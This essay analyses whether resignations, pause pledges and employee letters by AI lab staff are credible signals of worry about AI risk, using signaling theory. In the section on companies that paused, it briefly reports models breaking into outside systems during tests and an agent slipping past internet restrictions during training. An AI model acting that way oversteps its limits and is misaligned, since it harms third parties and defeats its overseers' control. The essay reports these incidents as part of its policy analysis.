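Even inside AI companies, resigning is stronger evidence of worry than staying is of its absence. Suppose that in a given year 2% of worried employees and 0.1% of unworried ones resign and publicly blame the danger of AI. A resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises a reader's estimate that the employee is worried from 50% to about 95%. Staying has a ratio of about 0.98 and lowers the estimate by half a percentage point. Carrying on is more revealing in a company head, who could stop a whole programme. If 30% of worried heads would do that and no unworried ones would, carrying on lowers the estimate that a head is worried from 50% to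 41%. That is some evidence that his stated worry is insincere, but far from proof.

### Paying now and paying later

Governments have similar trouble being believed when they threaten war, since anyone can make a threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to make a threat more credible. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie his hands by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning. As the political scientist Slantchev explains, leaders bear the first kind of cost whatever happens, and the second only if they fail to do what they said.

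In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, because they lose nothing if the threat works, whereas mobilising troops costs money either way. But tying their hands also makes war more likely, since a leader who then meets resistance finds it hard to back down. The logic that rules out bluffing in the model doesn't hold in every real case, which Fearon listed as a puzzle.

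Resigning over AI is mostly a sunk cost. A company that promises to stop training if a safety test goes badly is trying to tie its hands.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating these two differences gives four kinds of signal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a guide for policymakers.

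| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Continuing checks on AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
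| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of it by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

Quek compares reducible costs, the least familiar kind, to packing your bags before threatening to move out after a quarrel. Packing is a nuisance, but it makes leaving easier, so the threat sounds more serious. Similarly, an AI company that pays for interpretability tools, which help people see how a model arrives at its answers, recovers part of the expense only if it later uses them.

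Real acts tend to combine more than one kind of costly signal. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance an instalment cost, and Slantchev argues that military actions both sink costs and tie hands. A testing facility also makes later tests cheaper, so it is partly a reducible cost, although CSET classes it as a sunk cost. CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender bears a cost if they back down, but this describes only tied hands, since someone who resigns bears the cost whatever happens next.

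### What two researchers gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI wanted departing staff to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the great majority of what he owned. After an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares.

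That reprieve hardly weakens the signal, which depends on the loss he expected when he refused. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would take the shares, he was accepting an expected loss of $850,000 for the freedom to criticise it. Signing a statement doesn't show that someone would give up that much. But the sum measures how much he wanted to be able to speak, and people can want that out of anger at an employer as well as fear of AI. Within weeks, he used the freedom to help write the right-to-warn letter.

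Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X that soon had over 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, where staff must stay six months before any shares vest. He told Mills he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

His timing is more informative than the resignation alone. Someone who was merely tired of the job would probably have waited two more months for the shares. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Mills notes that earlier researchers who left AI companies over safety did so after years of work and presumably after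 their shares had vested.

Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI. If alarm about AI raises the value of AI companies, as the cynics think, he still stood to gain from spreading it. But he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote OpenAI.

Coxon exposed no wrongdoing, though Mills calls him a whistleblower. He told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on the Greek news site Reporter.gr that relays the Wall Street Journal, adds that he found the company's safety efforts sincere. He objected to the direction of the AI race. He thought that competing companies would inevitably cut corners, and that none of them could responsibly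 build superhuman AI unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. His resignation is strong evidence that he believed this forecast, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding something.

Two colleagues backed him publicly and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Nolan reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who runs another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both took some risk by posting this just before a stock market listing, though nobody has reported that either suffered for it.

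Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill that would halt AI development and outlaw superintelligence. He wrote that even the people who make AI concede it might endanger humanity's future, as Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). He could have written the same in 2023 about the extinction statement, and he had already called for a pause in August, so Coxon's sacrifice probably didn't change his mind, though it gave him an occasion to repeat his view to a large audience.

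### Promises to stop

A company has far more to give up than any researcher, and it can promise to give it up. How much readers learn from the promise depends on how likely the company is to have to keep it and on what happens if the company breaks it.

Suppose one company head is worried about AI risk and another is not. Either would gain 2.5 units of goodwill by promising to stop training if a model fails a danger test. If they stopped, the worried head would lose 4 units, after allowing for the harm he thinks he would prevent, and the unworried head would lose 10. Angry staff, customers or regulators would penalize either of them for breaking the promise. If a model fails the test, each head will stop training or break the promise, depending on which loses him less.

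| Chance that the test fails | Penalty for breaking the promise | Who promises | Who stops if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Both | Neither |
| 50% | 12 | Only the worried head | The worried head |
| 10% | 6 | Both | Only the worried head |
| 10% | 12 | Both | Both |

With a 10% chance of failure and a penalty of 12, both heads make the promise, so readers can learn nothing from it about what either believes, but they can predict very well what both will do. Coxon's resignation is good evidence of what he believed, but it leaves Anthropic free to go on as before. With a penalty of only 1, the promise is evidence of neither beliefs nor future conduct, and once readers realise this they should stop giving anyone goodwill for making it.

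In August 2026, a month before Coxon left, Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg and quoted their companies' promises. thezvi reprints the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk if it could not reduce that risk. OpenAI said the same year that it would halt further development at a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Sanders said that the time to act had come, and that the Senate would act if the companies didn't.

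All three promises leave the companies a way out. The wording "and/or" in Anthropic's promise would have allowed it to keep training and only postpone a release. Meta and OpenAI can say they have reduced the risk or that their safeguards are strong, and they themselves decide whether that is true.

According to thezvi, OpenAI had invoked the critical threshold for its unreleased model Astra days before his essay and had locked the model down, but wasn't interested in an extended pause. OpenAI confirmed in its post *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level in hacking. Two days later it began a limited release, with the model's advanced hacking abilities blocked for ordinary users. OpenAI kept its promise if the safeguards were strong enough, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they were. A company faces few consequences for breaking a promise when nobody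 can detect it.

Anthropic had already dropped the pledge that Sanders quoted when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that changes a promise before it is tested can't be caught breaking it. The change doesn't seem to have been ruinous, since Anthropic filed for its stock market listing four months later, although investors might have valued it differently with the pledge intact.

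The weaker pledge may still be more informative. If Anthropic was never going to stop while a rival was close behind, the old wording misled readers about its conduct, and the new wording corrects this. The change also suggests that Anthropic expected consequences for breaking the promise, since otherwise it could have left the old text on its website.

By quoting the promises, Sanders was trying to make them more damaging to break, which is how leaders tie their hands in Fearon's account. He couldn't have done that with the extinction statement, because it contained no promises. But one senator can't fine a company, and the credibility of his threat to legislate depends on his chance of getting the votes.

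### Companies that did stop

After their models broke into outside systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated, Nolan reports. Axios reported that OpenAI had halted for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

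Pauses like these are expensive, but a company unworried about extinction might have made them too. Airlines ground planes after a crash without believing that aviation threatens civilisation. OpenAI's models had attacked another firm's computers, which Sanders called a clear violation of federal law. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Fear of lawsuits explains a two-week pause about as well as fear of extinction does. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

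OpenAI's actions in late September are better evidence. After one of its agents slipped past internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. A company can't know what a pause with no end date will cost, which should deter one that only wants good press. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, because customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions.

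Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wouldn't count a delayed release as a sacrifice. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he argues that the companies have followed the same routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. On his account, a company loses some revenue by holding a model back but recovers it at the launch, when everyone wants to see the model that was supposedly too dangerous to sell. Even a company that wasn't worried about the risks would then gain from the delay.

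Anthropic's earlier delay in releasing Claude fits his account less well. The company had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but held it back. CSET treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Few people outside the industry had heard of Claude at the time, so publicity is an unlikely motive. But a sacrifice that nobody sees can't persuade anyone when it happens, and Amodei's later account of it is talk, although former colleagues could contradict it. The delay also didn't prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

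Third-party evaluators working inside AI companies could make the companies' conduct easier to judge. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Announcing this took little effort, but hosting the evaluators would be an instalment cost, since they take up staff time and may find something embarrassing in any given month.

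Evaluators would matter most for the company's other promises. If an outsider has seen a failed test, the company can't quietly ignore the result, so breaking its word carries a larger penalty. In the example of the two heads, suppose the test is as likely to fail as not. When the penalty is 1, both heads make the promise and neither keeps it. Raising the penalty to 12 leaves only the worried head willing to make the promise, and he keeps it.

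In early October 2026 the two pledges were less than a month old. Anyone checking whether they have led to action should ask whether the evaluators can examine unreleased models and publish their findings without permission. If the company can dismiss an evaluator for an unwelcome report, having one adds very little to the penalty for breaking a pledge.

### Why a worried person might stay

By Whittaker's test, Hubinger is insincere, because he thinks AI could well kill everyone and works for a company that builds it. But his job is to make the models safer, and if he left, Anthropic would carry on with one fewer worried person on staff. If the most worried tenth of a safety team resigned every year, the team would eventually be made up of people who worry less about the risk. People who leave also can no longer see what happens inside the company, so they can't report the next incident.

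But staff who stay may have less influence than they think, and some of their work may make a dangerous product easier to sell. Leaving can also increase a person's influence, as it did for Coxon, whose post reached an audience that few internal memos reach. AI companies still need researchers and have reason to fear losing them, which gives researchers leverage, but that leverage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

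Employees might do better to threaten to leave together unless the company meets a condition than to leave one at a time. In Fearon's terms, they would then be tying their hands instead of sinking costs. Nobody would have to leave if the threat worked, but if it failed, they would have to resign or lose their credibility, the same risk that Fearon's leaders face.

Company heads have a different reason to continue. A rival may do the work if they stop. Suppose two labs are racing, and each gains 50 units by continuing. A catastrophe would cost each of them 1,000 units. Its probability is 10% if both continue, 7% if only one does and zero if neither does. If its rival continues, a lab that stops lowers the probability by 3 percentage points. That is worth 30 units to the lab, less than the 50 it would give up, so it continues. If the rival stops, stopping too is worth 70 units, so the lab stops.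 A company head in this position can be sincere when he says he would slow down if the others did.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the danger is now too great for this excuse. He denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does. He thinks it is no longer rational for anyone to work on making frontier models more capable, and that if one lab stopped, the rest could follow more easily. He accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In the example, doubling the probabilities to 20% and 14% makes stopping alone worth 60 units, more than the 50 from continuing.

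thezvi did not agree with Irving yet, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. So a lab that continues may have an unworried head, or one who puts the danger at 10% where Irving would put it higher, or one who expects no rival to follow. Readers see the same conduct in each case.

In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, Coxon wrote that warning shots like the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American labs to agree to control their pace. He was less hopeful about a global race, and thought that preventing one might take costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He could have believed all this and stayed. His resignation shows that he was worried and that he no longer thought his own work at Anthropic was a good response, and Hubinger evidently shares only the worry.

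### Leaving for other reasons

People also leave AI companies because they are exhausted, have quarrelled with a manager or want to do something else, and warning of a danger to humanity makes their departure look more dignified. According to Reporter.gr, one safety researcher left Anthropic earlier in 2026 to take up poetry, saying that the world was in peril. Both motives can be real, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision.

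Amodei and his co-founders also resigned, leaving OpenAI and starting Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has attributed his departure to differences in "vision and approach" and doubts about how responsibly OpenAI was developing AI, according to Tech Newsday. Their departure may have been entirely sincere, but it also led to a very valuable company. They had quit their jobs, as Whittaker would later ask, and then used data centres to develop their own AI. Anyone who took their resignation as a sign that they would stay out of the race was wrong.

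Coxon left two AI companies in 2026. He first moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, Reporter.gr reports, and the move gave him the prospect of valuable shares. An ambitious researcher with no fear of AI might easily have done the same. It is much harder to see why such a researcher would then leave Anthropic two months before receiving the shares.

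## What signing costs in practice

Coxon had also signed the pacing letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about six weeks before he resigned. The saved copy lists him by name among Anthropic's staff. Anyone can see roughly what he gave up by resigning, but it is harder to estimate what he risked by signing, because most of the things a signer risks never happen, and some would be invisible if they did.

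A signer might break a contract, lose a job or a promotion, annoy colleagues, hurt their employer's sales or look foolish. The evidence is much better for some of these risks than for others.

### Contracts and shares

In the best-documented case, OpenAI threatened to take away the shares of departing employees who, like Kokotajlo, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Such an agreement restricts criticism in general, so employees who wanted to stay free to sign a critical letter risked losing their shares.

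Whether signing a letter would have broken the agreement depends on the letter's text. The extinction statement, the superintelligence statement and the pacing letter criticise no company by name and reveal no secrets, so a former employee could probably have signed any of them safely. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a claim that a company's lawyer could more easily call disparagement.

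Some of those signers said they feared retaliation, and the list suggests they mainly feared their current employers. Five of the 13 still worked at an AI company. Of those five, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Six of the eight who had left AI companies signed openly. OpenAI had recently backed down over vested shares, which probably made signing easier for people who had left. With only 13 people, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 9% of the time.

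The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), the bill would have let employees report dangerous models to California's attorney general or labour commissioner, and legislators widened these protections shortly after the right-to-warn letter came out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even if he had approved it, a right to report dangerous models would not obviously have helped someone who had only signed a statement of opinion.

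### Jobs and promotions

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a letter supporting it. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113.

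The risk of signing depended on where people worked. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic considered it good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. By signing, they publicly contradicted their employers. Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal, had less to fear because its owner, Elon Musk, had praised the bill.

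Tech.co speculated that the OpenAI signers might face Altman's anger. About a year later, the apparent OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark's post said that, as far as he knew, none of them had met any pushback. His reply is some evidence, since he would probably have heard about an open reprisal against a colleague. But 15 signers are too few to show that signing was safe. If each had faced an independent 18% risk of punishment, there would still have been a 5% chance that all 15 escaped it. Even if all 37 signers at the opposing companies had gone unpunished, the chance of that would have been about the same with an 8% risk for each.

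Even a small risk can deter someone with a lot to lose. An engineer with $1 million in unvested shares who sees a 2% chance of being dismissed for signing accepts an expected loss of $20,000 by doing so. The people who signed presumably expected the least trouble, so their experience may understate the risk for colleagues who did not sign.

Tegmark's acquaintance kept his name off the superintelligence statement because he feared for his career, which is evidence that signing can be risky. He too is one person, and Tegmark didn't say whether a manager had warned the man or he was guessing. Both accounts could be accurate. The two men may work for different companies, and an employer can more easily tolerate staff who want safety tests than staff who want to ban its main project.

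Two signers of the right-to-warn letter evidently still had careers in the industry two years later. Nanda was at Google in July 2026 and signed the pacing letter by name. So did a Daniel M. Ziegler of Anthropic, presumably the Daniel Ziegler who had signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 as a former OpenAI employee. We can't tell from either case whether anyone else lost a promotion. An open reprisal is easy to see, as when a US agency put about 140 staff on leave after a critical letter. But a manager who quietly gives the better project to someone else can claim another reason, and the person who missed out may never know.

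### Ridicule, standing and lost business

When the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in 2023, it wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of AI. It didn't explain why, but fear of looking foolish is a likely reason. Yet in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited by Fortune (2026), the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers who didn't know their colleagues shared this worry had reason to keep quiet, and a list of several hundred respectable names made it easier for others to speak.

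Signers still face ridicule. Steven Sinofsky mocked the pacing letter with the line "They could just stop", quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The line is embarrassing for Amodei, who runs one of the companies, but a junior engineer who also signed can ignore it because junior engineers have no power to stop anything. Ridicule therefore probably hurts senior signers most, while junior signers have more to fear from their managers.

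Signers can also lose standing with people who share their other opinions. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, whose comment thezvi reprints, expected the signature to upset "my accelerationist followers", who want AI to advance faster. McCoy made them a promise to fight against a permanent pause. Explaining a signature this way reduces the loss of standing but also narrows what readers can infer from the signature.

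Lost business depends more on what a company does than on what its staff sign. The pacing letter doesn't ask any company to slow down, but *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter about military uses of AI, did ask employers to take a commercial risk. According to Lee (2026), the letter said the Department of War was threatening to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing the department's terms. Google and OpenAI would have risked similar treatment by refusing too.

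### A letter that employers endorsed

The share of anonymous signers gives a rough idea of how risky employees considered each letter.

| Employee letter | Signers | Anonymous | Employers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | The letter demanded concessions from them |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | 113 to about 120 | Some | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic considered it good on balance |
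| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Over 450 | About half | The letter urged them to refuse military demands |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | 1,134 on launch day | 267 (24%) | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

Anthropic endorsed the pacing letter more clearly than OpenAI did. Its statement, quoted by thezvi, begins "We support this petition" and mentions that the company's chief executive had signed. OpenAI agreed in its statement that the world may one day need to pace AI development and offered to help build the tools, but the quoted part doesn't mention the letter. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI had been involved in the letter's wording.

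When a company helps to write a petition, its staff take less risk by signing, but the text is also less likely to include a request the company would refuse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, added in his comment that he would "like to see labs start designing these mechanisms voluntarily", before the government gets involved. The shared text contains no such request, which leaves OpenAI with nothing to do beyond what it had already offered. The organisers may never have wanted the request, so its absence doesn't show that OpenAI kept it out.

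Signers could take an additional risk by writing a comment, although according to the site, all comments are personal and need not represent any company's views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his by agreeing with points OpenAI had already made. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". That goes far beyond the company's statement, so it is better evidence of what Carroll thinks than his signature alone.

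### Why a quarter still hid their names

Some people evidently aren't comfortable signing openly even when their employer backs the letter. Most of the 267 anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* must have worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, which had endorsed it. Gold reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond. On the saved copy, at least 115 of Google's 191 signers and at least 50 of Meta's 62 gave their names, so the two companies had at most 88 anonymous signers. Even if all 18 signers from other employers were anonymous too, at least 161 worked for Anthropic or OpenAI.

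Timing may explain part of this. The letter circulated before its launch, so some people signed before either company had publicly supported it and before Altman had commented on the wording. This explanation is more plausible for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in early June. An Anthropic employee who signed in July was repeating the company's published view.

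Others may have withheld their names for reasons other than their employer's current view of the letter. A future employer might dislike it, or OpenAI might change its mind while the list stays online. The signers were also petitioning an administration that, as The Next Web notes, had argued that international AI governance would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. A foreign employee might not want to appear on such a petition, though Christian Ryan of Anthropic signed by name and called himself "a foreign national" in his comment. Some people also don't want strangers to find their names.

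The Meta signers are harder to explain. More than four in five of them gave their names, despite Zuckerberg's launch-day attack on his rivals' talk of doom. Their chief scientist's signature may have reassured them, and more than a dozen worked in safety, security or related testing, where worrying about AI is part of the job. Colleagues who were more afraid of Zuckerberg may not have signed at all, so the share of anonymous signers can understate employees' fear where it is strongest.

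### What anonymity does to the signal

An anonymous signature can be informative, even though it may look like cheap talk, because hiding the name removes publicity as a reason to sign insincerely. In the earlier example, signing was worth 10 units to a worried expert and 2 to an unworried one. Suppose that 2 units in each case come from publicity. Signing anonymously is then worth 8 to the worried expert and nothing to the unworried one. If signing by name costs 12 units and signing anonymously costs 1, neither expert signs by name and only the worried one signs anonymously, so only the anonymous list is informative.

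Hiding signers' names deters unworried experts only if publicity is all they want. Someone who signs to annoy a manager, or because the policy would hurt a competitor, still gets what they want anonymously. When signing anonymously takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk, these people will sign along with the experts who are worried.

Readers also need to know that the anonymous signers exist. Lee reports that everyone who signed *We Will Not Be Divided* had to be verified, including those who withheld their names. That keeps out pranksters, but verifying that someone works at Google reveals very little about what they know. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, and most of them don't train frontier models. The named signers of the pacing letter include recruiters and sales staff as well as leading researchers, and readers can tell them apart by job title, but the anonymous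 entries on the saved copy show only an employer.

Offering anonymity can make the remaining names more informative, because everyone who signed openly had a safer choice. How informative they are depends on the employer. An Anthropic employee who added his name below Amodei's may have acted out of courage or loyalty, while a Meta employee who openly signed the same statement on the day Zuckerberg attacked talk of doom was less likely to be trying to please his boss.

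Someone who signs under a pseudonym can put their reputation at risk without revealing their legal name. The OpenAI employee known online as roon, for example, signed as "Roon". Readers who follow him can compare the signature with years of his posts, which they can't do for an entry marked "Anonymous".

### Signing only if others do

Tegmark offered to hold an employee's signature until a certain number of colleagues had also signed. Each employee chooses the number, and Tegmark suggested 5 or 10. This lets employees share the risk, because nobody has to be the first or only name from a company, and the employer can't easily punish a whole group without losing people it needs.

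Suppose an angry employer would cause 24 units of trouble, split evenly among the employees who sign. Signing is again worth 10 units to worried employees and 2 to unworried ones.

| Other signers required (*N*) | Trouble for each signer | Who would accept these terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | Nobody |
| 1 | 12 | Nobody |
| 5 | 4 | Only the worried |
| 10 | 2.2 | Only the worried |
| 20 | 1.1 | Both |

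Both of the numbers Tegmark suggests work in this example, but a larger group would protect its members so well that signing would no longer show they were worried. If the employer were angrier, the right number would be higher.

An employee who will sign if two colleagues do is accepting more trouble than one who needs twenty, but the public never sees these numbers. Readers see several names together and should not treat them as separate judgements, because each person signed on condition that the others did.

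Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If five employees will each sign only if five others do, none of them signs, but a sixth with the same condition would let them all sign. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the superintelligence statement as of November 2025, so a colleague who had asked for five others would still have been waiting. Employees must also trust Tegmark to keep the list secret, since a leak would expose them before they had the protection of a group.

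The organisers of the pacing letter gave signers much of the same protection without formal conditions by collecting names before publishing the text. More than a thousand names appeared on the first day, so nobody had to be the first to sign publicly. In the example above, dividing the trouble among just Meta's 62 signers would leave each with less than half a unit, too little to deter an unworried colleague from signing.

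## Whether signers believe the text and act on it

Readers usually have to guess what signers believe, but for *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed it. They were computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the paper for a course. They sent 143 emails, contacting the first hundred signers with public email addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The version they posted was not peer reviewed, though the interviewees read and approved how it represented them.

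Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer hadn't read all of it.

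Signers can want a pause without expecting one, just as people often vote sincerely for a party they expect to lose. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought that stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, more clearly signed without wanting the pause that the letter demanded. He told the students that he didn't want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". In a shorter version for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many interviewees had neither expected nor advocated a pause.

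All of them did think that AI was moving too fast, and they hoped the letter would get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Reiner thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Although he rejected the letter's wording, he was concerned enough about AI to raise the idea of regulating advanced systems as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

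The interviewees mostly worried about problems such as misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few who feared extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build it. For most of the interviewees, then, a signature on the pause letter was not a sign that they feared extinction.

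### Signing a demand as a protest

The case for specific demands depends on people refusing to sign demands they disagree with. Some do refuse, including the people who rejected the superintelligence statement over a single clause. But Perilli and Baeza-Yates signed a specific demand as a general protest, and signatures like theirs make specific wording less informative about what signers believe.

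Suppose 100 of 1,000 experts want a pause, 400 only want slower development or stricter rules, and 500 are content. If 60% of the first group sign a call for a pause and 30% of the second group sign it as a protest, the list has 180 names, but only 60 of the signers (33%) want a pause. A vague complaint that AI is moving too fast might attract 60% of both groups, giving 300 signers, of whom 20% want a pause. Readers still learn something from the specific wording, but far less than if everyone meant what they signed.

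Struckman and Kupiec can't show how common protest signatures are, because about three quarters of their emails got no contribution and signers with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. Still, even if everyone who didn't reply had hoped for a pause, roughly a quarter of the people they contacted had not. They also surveyed only signers, so they couldn't compare them with experts who refused to sign because they took the text literally.

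### Believing more than the text

Some employees who signed the pacing letter wanted much more than it asked for. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whose comment thezvi reprints in full, endorsed the letter as written but found its tone too optimistic. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, and gave another 30% to a future with some good in it that would fall far short of what a wiser civilisation could have achieved. He warned that these figures were very approximate and would change from day to day.

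Dean Ball of OpenAI signed the same text, but expects things to go extraordinarily well if people exercise even "moderate prudence". He says he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Thomas wants to use the extra time for outside audits of AI companies, research into how models work and better defences against biological threats.

The comments on the saved copy of *Pacing the Frontier* vary almost as much. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic wrote that building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them was "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Francesca Surraco wanted binding regulation immediately. David Clyde, who works on training new models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

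Others were less worried. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said it might never be necessary. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that a slowdown meant putting more of the industry's effort into safety rather than doing less research and development.

Readers can't assume that a signer's position is close to the text. Perilli signed the pause letter but wanted no company to stop. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, signed the pacing letter, which asked for no slowdown, and commented that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Bennett's position was thus more radical than Perilli's, although the letter he signed was less so. The commenters may not be typical of signers, since people with strong opinions are probably more likely to comment.

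### Musk after the pause letter

Elon Musk had already begun building an AI company when he signed the pause letter. He incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date of the letter, announced it in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

None of this broke the letter's terms. xAI itself said the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have covered it, and the six months had passed by the time it came out. But anyone who expected Musk to help slow the race because he had signed a letter criticizing it would have been wrong.

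One explanation for Elon Musk signing the pause letter while starting xAI is that a pause would have held back OpenAI while his new company, which had no model yet, hired staff and bought chips. That would have been a good reason to sign even if he wasn't worried about AI. The other explanation is that he was afraid of AI and wanted a company he trusted, his own, to be among the leading developers. He had been warning about AI since 2014 and helped found OpenAI the following year, which is better evidence of his worry than the signature. His later support for SB 1047 is further evidence, since the bill would probably have applied to xAI too.

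Under either explanation, he would have signed the letter and founded the company. His signature was therefore weak evidence of what he would do next, even if he was sincere.

### Selection and commitment

If people or companies that sign something later behave better than those that don't, they may already have been different, which is selection, or signing may have changed what they did, which is commitment. Suppose 60% of signers and 40% of non-signers test their products carefully. If 60% of the signers already did so before they signed, the whole gap is selection. If only 40% of them did, and the non-signers haven't changed, the whole gap is commitment.

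A signature can help predict conduct whether signing commits signers to being more careful or careful people and companies are more likely to sign, because signers are more careful than non-signers in both cases. A government that collects promises to change conduct needs the commitment. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to observe signers before and after they sign, and preferably compare them with similar people or companies that never sign.

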